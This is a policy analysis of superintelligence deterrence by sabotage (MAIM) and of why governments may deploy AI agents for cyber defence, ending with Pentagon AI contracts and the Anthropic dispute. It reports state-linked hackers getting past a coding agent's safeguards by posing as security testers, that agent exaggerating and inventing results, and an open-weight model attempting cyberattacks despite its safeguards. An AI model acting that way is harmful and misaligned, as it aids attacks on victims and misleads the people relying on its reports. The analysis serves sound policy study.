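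### Poor visibility

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but that these are poor guides to progress that comes from better algorithms, model designs or use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said that it surprised them. States would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and spying can itself cause trouble, because a spy sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

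A government could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose one of 20 large AI projects is a real bid, and an intelligence agency detects 90% of real bids but also wrongly suspects 10% of harmless projects. On average, it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. Waiting for better evidence would reduce mistaken attacks but might give a real bid time to succeed.

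Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility into rivals' AI projects makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotage gives states another way to act on mistaken beliefs about their rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that states should use inspections to improve visibility, and that the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular because a state needs the threat to get inspections, but can't threaten sabotage credibly until it can see what its rival is doing.

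Abecassis overstates the circularity, because states already learn a good deal through ordinary espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. Spying could therefore give rivals enough knowledge to begin bargaining, though it would not be a safe basis for deciding to bomb a target.

### Dispersed and hardened computing

Deterrence also depends on whether sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could put data centres underground, spread training across many sites or rebuild what it lost. MIRI doubts that software sabotage could do more than slow a project down, since developers watch training closely and can return to a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, is the best-known case of destroying machinery through software. Abecassis cites an estimate that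 it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He also reports that when the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects in tabletop exercises, both kept making progress, but more slowly.

Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics underestimate how vulnerable AI development is. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to build underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile. A state could protect all this, but the cost would slow its research and the construction would alert its rivals.

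In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the company. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, and its customers in the region lost services. The attacks support one of Hendrycks and Khoja's points, that a modern data centre is a large, fixed target that relatively cheap weapons can put out of action.

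The strikes provide much less support for MAIM as a whole. The three sites provided general cloud computing, and there is no sign that the strikes interrupted the training of a leading AI model. Customers could move work to Amazon's data centres in other regions, and an AI developer might do the same. The strikes also came during a war, so they provide little evidence about whether a state at peace would attack data centres on the territory of a nuclear power.

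If sabotage can only delay a project, the threat of it may be too weak. Suppose a government values dominance at G, would lose L if sabotage ruined its project, and expects sabotage to succeed with probability d. If it otherwise gains nothing, and cares only about these average results, the threat deters it when d × L is greater than (1 − d) × G, which means

d > G / (G + L)

If dominance is worth 100 to a state and its AI project is worth 10, sabotage must succeed at least 91% of the time to deter it. If the attacker also threatened damage that raised the total loss to 100, a success rate just above 50% would be enough. This is why MIRI expects that states would have to threaten broader punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war. Abecassis acknowledges that a cautious government might be easier to deter than this calculation suggests, because it may not want to risk a huge investment.

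Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project, because it would lose roughly as much by giving the project up as by having a rival destroy it. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack. A government that thought it was nearly finished would therefore have strong reasons to hurry and to hide its progress.

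Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats aimed at fully automated AI research could push that state towards less risky methods, and fortifying its data centres would leave it less money for research. If it refused both inspections and talks, its rivals would also learn that its intentions were hostile. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that MAIM prevents races. But fortification is weak evidence of hostility, since a government that only wanted to protect its cloud services from drones would do much the same.

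Some of the critics want governments to make the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mazarr's version includes dispersing and concealing data centres and building in spare capacity. A government can't fully follow this advice and also leave its AI projects open to sabotage, as MAIM requires. Leaving them exposed makes more sense if the main danger is one state's sudden bid for dominance, while resilience makes more sense if the main danger is a mistaken attack.

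*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by a team at MIRI, argues that deterrence by sabotage would be difficult because security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. Security would have to stay in that range as both attackers and defenders improved. The team thinks a world that relied on threats of sabotage would carry a high risk of war.

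### Escalation

An attack meant only to stop an AI project could provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide not to sabotage the American project, and its threat to do so would then fail as a deterrent. Missile strikes would be even riskier because, according to Delaney, China does not appear to have long-range missiles that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear if it fired them at the United States.

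Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would watch the other's AI work with near paranoia, which could produce what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also describe the threat of sabotage as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja think this description confuses self-defence with aggression, because it is the state seeking total dominance that upsets the balance. They argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence, and that it would be easier to manage with agreed lines and gradual steps than in an unplanned attack during a crisis.

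This defence is most convincing at the bottom of the escalation ladder. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another without going to war, and a small intrusion can show displeasure at little risk. The defence is less convincing higher up, where each side would have to guess how far the other was willing to go. A secret attack is also a poor way to communicate a demand. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent whoever is responsible. But a government that can't tell sabotage from an ordinary fault will learn nothing about its rival's demands, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it.

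### Whether the argument applies to expert-level agents

MAIM is a proposal about superintelligence, and expert-level agents fit its assumptions badly because the first premise requires a rival to expect near-total disempowerment. Such agents could still bring a large military advantage, but China would have little reason to risk nuclear war over it if Chinese companies expected to have similar agents soon. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. If the probability of the first premise fell to 10% and Delaney's other two estimates stayed the same, the combined probability would be under 4%.

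Mazarr doubts that even superintelligence would arrive all at once. He expects it to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and often to take years to produce practical advantages. His description fits expert-level agents even better, and no single step in their development would justify an attack on them.

A state would also have no single project to attack. Destroying a training run might stop a company from creating a new model, but the company could keep copies of its existing models in many places. To deprive a rival of agents already in use, a state would have to destroy much of the computing power that runs them, along with the services that ordinary businesses use. That would be closer to attacking the rival's economy than to sabotaging a weapons programme.

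Agents that do AI research are the exception. A defence of MAIM posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that the gap between countries' capabilities is what matters, and that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if progress accelerates. If AI made research ten times faster in one country, six months there would bring as much progress as five years at the old pace. A rival might then see expert-level agents as the start of a bid for superintelligence, and the argument for sabotage would apply to them too. But the rival would have to know that the agents were speeding up AI research that much, and even METR, with access to Anthropic's staff and data, has had trouble measuring such a speed-up.

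States could also use expert-level agents for sabotage. The lower steps of the escalation ladder mostly involve breaking into networks, which agents have learned to do quickly on AISI's test ranges. Cheaper attacks would suit states that have no hope of winning an AI race. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader, because it cannot otherwise compete. A government that finds MAIM implausible could still expect more intrusions into its data centres, and would have to decide how to defend them.

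## Why a state would deploy agents for defence

A government can doubt every claim about superintelligence and still have to decide what to do about attackers who use AI agents. The third step of the argument predicts that many governments will respond with defensive deployment, the operational use of agents to protect the state, for example to find and repair software flaws or warn of attack. The prediction depends on five premises:

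1. Hostile states or criminals will have expert-level agents.
2. Human staff and older tools cannot match the speed and volume of attacks by those agents.
3. Agents give a defender real protection.
4. A state that waits bears the cost of waiting alone.
5. Doubts about reliability will not outweigh that cost in a government's judgement.

The first three premises are factual claims, and tests and real attacks can provide evidence for or against them. The fifth is about how governments decide. The fourth involves both, because the harm from waiting is a fact, but a government has to act on an estimate of it. Governments could also deploy agents if they mistakenly believe one of the first four premises.

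### What attackers will have

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using its coding agent to break into companies and government bodies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity* that the hackers presented the work to the agent as a defensive security test. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, but the hackers did not need to build their own model because a commercial product was good enough.

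Attackers can also download an open-weight model, and the supplier can't then cut off their access as it could by closing an account. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart tested one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step cyber range. It reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

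*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes why some people still expect attackers to make little use of agents. Real attacks require stealth and discipline, so attackers may avoid tools that are costly and often fail. The campaign that Anthropic discovered gives this view some support. The agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results, and the hackers had to check its work by hand. The paper replies that early phishing kits were also unreliable, yet made money because criminals could use them on a huge scale. This reply is convincing for criminals, who can tolerate thousands of failures, but less so for a spy agency that may get only one chance at a well-guarded target.

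No known attacker has an agent that meets the full definition of an expert-level agent. The argument doesn't depend on one, since an agent that is expert only at hacking would create the same problem for a defender. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025), Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory guessed that a single agent able to replace a skilled human was probably a decade or more away. That guess now looks too cautious, because less than two years later GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range on every attempt, although this doesn't make it a complete replacement for a hacker.

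### Speed and volume

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that AI is sharply reducing the time between the discovery of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks*, defenders can no longer safely wait weeks to install a patch, a change to a program that fixes a known flaw.

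The number of flaws found may be a bigger problem than speed. Suppose a ministry's staff can repair 50 flaws a month. They can keep up if people find 40 a month, but if agents find 200, the backlog grows by 150 a month and reaches 1,800 after a year. An attacker may need only one of them. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate danger may be AI finding ordinary flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

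They also provide the best reason to doubt the premise. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into networks with sound basic security. If that remains true, a state could protect itself with careful work by ordinary staff. But many organisations have neglected the basics for years, and a large government has thousands of networks to protect.

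Defenders' delays also have causes that agents can't remove. Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that the obstacle to automated defence is usually organisational politics more than technology. If a hospital needs three weeks to approve restarting a server, an agent that writes the repair in a minute will save very little time. Agents could therefore fail to solve the problem even if Premise 2 is true.

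### How much protection agents give

Agents have already prevented some attacks. In July 2025 Google's agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers knew about the flaw, and Google's discovery allowed it to be patched before they could use it. Two British pilot projects have helped to find and patch more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. That figure does not show how many of the flaws staff would have found without the agents.

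*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended in 23 contests. Defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. These figures overstate the defenders' advantage, because a defender has to close every way in. If a system had five flaws and an agent had a 54.3% chance of patching each one independently, it would patch all five only about 5% of the time. When the experimenters required defenders to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, the defenders' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

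The same paper cites another experiment in which defending agents watched and responded in real time. Attackers succeeded in 0 to 55% of attempts, depending on the set-up.

Survey evidence is harder to interpret. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study that found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security lost, on average, over $2 million less per breach. Those organisations may also have had bigger security budgets and better staff, which would have reduced their losses anyway.

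Chismon objects that defenders can't use agents as freely as attackers do. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital can't risk its own agent doing so. He expects the threat from AI attacks to grow and thinks automated defence may struggle to keep up. A defending agent also gives attackers another target. Oesch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers recognised that an attacker was an AI and changed their system's responses to make it fail. An attacker could try the same technique on an agent guarding a network.

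The premise is therefore strongest for agents that search for flaws and propose repairs, since people can test a repair before using it. It is weaker for agents that respond to attacks on live systems, where speed matters most and mistakes do the most harm.

### Who pays for waiting

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a workshop that a Canadian think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office held in March 2025. They write that a country that adopts too little AI may fall behind in intelligence and defence, and its economy may become too weak to pay for its security, while one that adopts too much may create new weaknesses in its critical systems or gradually hand decisions to machines. They think it may be impossible for any country to keep to the best level of adoption by itself, because its competitors will not wait. Pruet and colleagues add that if only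 the largest investors could build AI that speeds up science, other countries might risk "military irrelevancy".

But when a state waits, other countries bear some of the harm. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the 2017 worm that disrupted English hospitals and spread to more than 200,000 computer systems around the world. One country's weak networks can endanger its neighbours, so they have a reason to help it.

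Waiting also has benefits. When Google's agent found the SQLite flaw, everyone who used the program could install the patch, whether or not they had an agent. A state that waits can learn from the accidents of states that deployed agents first. It still has to install patches quickly, because attackers can study a patch to work out what the flaw was.

How much a state loses by waiting also depends on how fast agents improve. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads are that short, a government that waits a year may still be able to buy agents about as good as its rival's, but it could not recover files that an attacker had stolen in the meantime.

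### How governments weigh doubts about reliability

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may have strong reasons to adopt highly capable AI that they know they can't reliably control, especially if they fear that competitors will do so. This is a judgement about incentives, and they don't support it with a record of government decisions.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) offers some evidence from security operations centres, whose staff watch for attacks on organisations' networks. In earlier research, doubts about reliability had kept adoption of language models low. The staff in this study had similar doubts and worried most about relying on the models too much, but many wanted to adopt them anyway because attackers were doing so. Their reasoning is very close to premise 5. However, they were stating their own willingness to adopt the models, and a minister who would have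 to answer for an accident might decide differently.

According to the study, an unreliable tool can be attractive because a false alarm takes only some of an analyst's time, while a missed attack can do far more harm. This is a good reason to add an agent to a team of analysts, but not to replace them, because the agent might miss attacks that they would have caught.

Governments may hesitate to deploy agents. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) lists lack of trust in AI, and the regulation that follows from it, as barriers to adoption. It expects government cyber agencies to be slower than private companies because of bureaucracy and their concern for security before deployment. Ministers may also worry about blame, since they can hold an attacker responsible for a breach but would have nobody else to blame if the government's own agent shut down a hospital network.

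Abiri argues that governments would be wrong to give up safeguards for speed, because rivals soon catch up and every country is left more exposed. But governments often act unwisely, so this argument would count against the premise only if it convinced enough ministers.

A government can also deploy agents partially. The NCSC advises organisations to automate the lowest-risk actions first, and these are often recommendations to a person. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Knack and Burke's finding that defence agents can contain threats quickly but need explicit authorisation for irreversible actions.

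An agent that takes 100,000 actions a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes ten mistakes a year. Those mistakes would hardly matter if each wasted an analyst's afternoon, but they would be intolerable if each cut off a city's electricity. Premise 5 is much more plausible for an agent whose mistakes only waste time. A government might then give that agent more authority as its staff got used to it, without ever deciding that it was reliable enough to act alone.

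### A deploy-or-wait game

A simple game shows how one state's decision can depend on what it expects another to do. Two states each choose whether to deploy agents or wait, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The numbers are invented.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A deploys** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

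Both states do best if both wait, because neither runs the risks of unreliable agents. A state that waits while the other deploys does worst, because it is exposed. Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that B will deploy. A's expected payoffs are

deploy: 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q

wait: 0q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 4q

Deploying is better for A when 3 − q is greater than 4 − 4q, or when q is greater than one third. A can therefore think B will probably wait and still do better to deploy. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will deploy, deploying is worth 2.6 to A and waiting is worth 2.4. If B reasons in the same way, both deploy and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had waited.

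Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but each may leave to catch a hare if he suspects the other will leave. Neither gains by leaving if he is sure the other will stay. Two states in this position could avoid deployment if each could convince the other that it would wait.

The result changes if the payoff from deploying alone is 5 instead of 3. Deploying is then worth 5 − 3q, which is more than the value of waiting, 4 − 4q, for every q. Each state does better to deploy whatever the other does, so neither can put much trust in a promise to wait unless someone can enforce it. This version is a prisoner's dilemma. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, expect states to face a one-off prisoner's dilemma once they believe that a huge engineering project could reach AGI within a few years. Their game is about building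 AGI, which they think could bring geopolitical dominance, whereas a tool that only repairs software would give its owner a much smaller advantage over a rival that waited.

The version that applies to defensive deployment depends on what the agents can do. An agent that only protects its owner is closer to the case where the payoff is 3. If the agent also gives its owner access to the other state's networks, the payoff could be 5, and the other state might not be able to tell which kind of agent it faced.

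In the game, both states choose once and at the same time, but real governments can change their decision each year. A state that could quickly detect a rival's deployment and copy it would be exposed only for a short time, so waiting would be safer than it is in the game. Slow procurement would make waiting riskier, because a ministry that needs three years to adopt agents has to decide long before it knows what its rival will do.

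### Attackers who do not wait

Criminals give a government a reason to deploy agents for defence even if no rival state does. Criminals have no network of their own that an agent's mistakes could damage, and treaties between governments do not bind them. A single intrusion can be very costly, whether or not the attackers use AI. One attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

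The game can include criminals with one more number. Let b be the losses to criminals that a state would prevent by deploying, whatever the other state does. Also let a be the expected cost of accidents with agents, beyond any that the original payoffs already include. Deploying is now better when

q > (1 + a − b) / 3

If a is zero, raising b from zero to 0.5 lowers the threshold from one third to one sixth, and raising it to 1.5 makes the state deploy even if it is certain that its rival will wait. If b is zero and accidents do 0.5 more harm than expected (a is 0.5), the threshold rises to one half. If a exceeds b by 2 or more, the state waits whatever its rival does.

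Both states would still be better off if neither deployed, as long as b is less than a + 2. When b is between a + 1 and a + 2, criminals have put the states in a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither state has become more hostile to the other. When b is above a + 2, both states gain from deploying, so there is no dilemma.

b measures the losses that agents would prevent, which may be much less than the losses criminals cause. If criminals do great damage but agents would stop little of it, b is small and the case for deploying them is weak. The pressure criminals create to deploy agents therefore depends on premise 3 as much as on premise 1.

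### Why smaller states face the same choice

Criminals looking for unpatched servers have no reason to spare small states. In 2022 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Small states also use much the same commercial software as large ones, so an agent that finds a flaw in it threatens all of them. Oesch and colleagues expect organisations that lack the money or knowledge for good defences to suffer most from attacks by agents. They also expect some small states to become attackers, since modest AI may be enough to disrupt a stronger neighbour.

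Having many possible attackers makes waiting riskier. Suppose a state faces ten others, and deployment by any one of them would leave it as exposed as deployment by its rival would in the two-state game. If each of the ten has an independent 5% chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. That is above the one-third threshold, even though each state is very likely to wait.

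But most states can't build the best agents and have to rely on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts called on the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Fable returned on 1 July, but Mythos returned only for a limited group of approved US government organisations and members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software.

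Access has also become a matter of diplomacy. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reports that three Japanese banks were said to have gained access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Even a close ally with its own testing institute can face delays. According to TechRadar, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. Britain later negotiated to keep its access.

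This dependence may lead a government to want its own agents, so that no foreign government can turn them off. It may also lead a government to delay deployment, because a ministry that had replaced its analysts with a foreign agent would be worse off if it lost access than one that had waited.

Satellite navigation is a precedent for building an alternative to a foreign system. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. An equivalent for AI would be very expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for the largest models to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a state would have to keep spending to avoid falling behind.

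Running an existing open-weight model on domestic computers is far cheaper, at an estimated tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a system that serves government and critical infrastructure. Such a model could review code, sort through logs and decide which patches are most urgent, even if attackers had a better one. *Certifying Ghosts* cites an experiment in which a small model that an organisation could run on its own machines defended as well as a leading one. If that result holds more widely, small states can afford useful agents, and many more governments will have to decide whether to deploy them.

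Even open-weight models do not make a country fully independent. The United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese ones, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, argues in Computer Weekly that a country can have national control without building its own system, as long as it manages its suppliers and data carefully. That is easier for Britain than for a country with few experts who can test what it buys.

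### What a state could do instead

A government that distrusts agents can **harden its networks** by installing patches promptly, replacing old systems, requiring stronger logins and dividing each network so that a stolen password gives access to only part of it. This takes money and skilled staff, and replacing the oldest systems can take years. If well-maintained networks could withstand expert-level agents, premise 2 would be false and the case for deployment would fail.

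The evidence on this is mixed. Known attacks have mostly exploited neglected basics, but agents also solved Zero Energy, in favourable conditions. Hardening is worth doing either way, and Chismon warns organisations not to delay it while they wait for automated defence. A government may also want agents to search for the flaws it has to fix, which would itself mean deploying them, though in one of the safer ways.

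**Disconnection** removes the attacker's easiest route. A power company could take its substations off outside networks, but it would have to send engineers to do what it now does remotely. Staff would also have to carry software updates to the machines by hand, which would delay patches. Disconnected systems can still be attacked. Stuxnet probably reached Iran's centrifuges on a USB drive, since the plant's control systems had no internet connection. A government may accept these drawbacks for nuclear command networks and a few other systems, and the argument for deploying agents is then much weaker for those systems. Banks, ports and tax offices can't disconnect without giving up much of what they do.

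A state could also **rely on an ally** to search its software for flaws and send it warnings and patches. The ally may want something in return, as when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technological cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Chatham House points out that alignment with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and recommends that middle powers share information and set up joint response teams. If the ally's help was prompt and its promises were credible, the state would not need to deploy agents itself. But the ally would still be using agents, and if it ran them inside the state's networks, the state would face most of the same risks from unreliable software.

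**Limiting attackers' access** is the only one of these alternatives aimed at premise 1. AI companies can check who their customers are, block suspicious requests and delay the release of dangerous models, and governments can control exports. These measures can also shut out defenders, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. The American controls on encryption in the 1990s are a discouraging precedent, because knowledge of encryption spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the United States had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

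Export controls can't keep agents from China, which builds its own, or from anyone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model. They might keep the best agents from criminals for some months. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes using this kind of delay to give defenders access to new AI capabilities first. Defenders would benefit only if they used those capabilities before attackers caught up, so a government that chose this policy would have to deploy agents sooner than it otherwise might.

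## What governments have done so far

During 2025 and 2026, several governments signed contracts with AI companies, and a few tried to obtain models that are unusually good at finding software flaws. These choices provide an early test of the prediction that many governments would deploy agents to protect themselves. The test is imperfect because most of the evidence comes from press releases, anonymous officials and companies with a commercial interest.

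### How to count a deployment

A government can show interest in agents long before it relies on them. Its progress has four stages:

1. Officials ask a company for access to a model.
2. The government signs a contract, perhaps before the product exists.
3. Staff try the system on real work, in few enough places that the government could easily drop it.
4. Staff in several units rely on the system in their daily work.

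Only the fourth stage clearly counts as deployment. A trial is weaker evidence, and a contract shows only that a government was willing to pay to explore the technology.

It also matters whether a government is using an agent or only a chat assistant. The same model can serve as either, so we can't tell from a contract for Gemini or Claude which one a ministry has. The prediction is about defence, so an agent that repairs flaws in a government's network counts, but one that proposes bombing targets does not, even if the government considers the whole war self-defence.

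### American contracts and chat assistants

The United States has published more than any other government. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows". The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each contract. All four together would come to less than 0.1% of one year's defence budget of nearly a trillion dollars.

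The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that came out through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from warfighting and intelligence to logistics and cybersecurity. They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on what future models might do and what might go wrong with them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that companies should not judge the risks of their own products. Cyber defence was one purpose among many, which is the important point for the prediction.

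The most widely used product of the Pentagon's AI programme is GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By May 2026 over 1.3 million people had used it, according to *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The department also claimed that users had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months.

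These numbers suggest wide but light use. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the average user wrote between 3 and 14 prompts a month, though some people no doubt used the site every day. The department did not say what it counted as an agent. When ChatGPT and Grok joined the site on 31 August, a person familiar with OpenAI's work said staff could, for example, automate filling out travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so some of the hundreds of thousands of agents may be little more than saved instructions for routine paperwork. GenAI.mil has reached the fourth stage, but mostly as an office assistant for unclassified work.

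### American agents

Some Pentagon agents do harder work. On 6 November 2026 Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference that an agent had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. His team built the agent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, while working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, then asked the cyber officers involved to help spread it, MeriTalk reports.

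If the figures are right, the agent took over or sped up at least 85% of the work. But they come from one officer describing his own team's product. He did not say what the task was, whether it was defensive, or how often the agent made mistakes. This is promising evidence of a trial, and it is closer to the predicted use than anything else the US military has described.

A second project, Thunderforge, uses agents for planning and simulation at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in Breaking Defense, says that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. In independent tests, planning teams with agents reportedly completed mission analysis 36% faster than teams without them, with results at least as good. The article promotes an e-book by Scale AI, the project's main contractor, and identifies the testers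 only as a leading defence research organisation. The 36% figure is best treated as a company's claim until someone publishes the test.

The Pentagon announced Agent Network, its most ambitious project, on 25 June 2026. The project's agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, including possible targets. The companies Palantir and Lumbra are helping to build it with three regional commands. Commanders still make every targeting decision, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Officials called it "warfighting AI at operational scale", but they promised testing during development, and the department's strategy describes the project as "development and experimentation". The project is therefore at the trial stage at most, and its purpose is largely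 offensive.

In April, the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg journalists saw the document, and their report appears in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts them and humans monitor it. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output, but adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

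This is close to the reasoning of the third step, in which fear of rivals outweighs doubts about reliability. But the document is about weapons, and it describes a possible future without authorising such systems. Pentagon policy still requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

### The dispute with Anthropic

As of March 2026, Claude was the only large AI model that had operated on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. By then the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over a follow-up agreement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that act without human supervision.

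The Pentagon set a deadline of Friday 27 February. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request", as The Information reported. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. American governments had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

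The Pentagon says a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. It also argued that Anthropic might secretly interfere with Claude after delivery. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government punished it for saying so publicly.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless". She found that Anthropic had no back door into models on national security systems. She also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make it supply its technology.

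On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, and that the company's good intentions made no legal difference. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it.

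The dispute offers some support for premise 5. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded the right to decide for itself. That demand doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to use Claude in such weapons. OpenAI, which signed its own agreement on 27 February, says the terms forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits close to the ones it had refused from Anthropic. Outsiders can't compare the terms properly, because the government blacked out the whole section on system oversight in the contract that The Intercept obtained.

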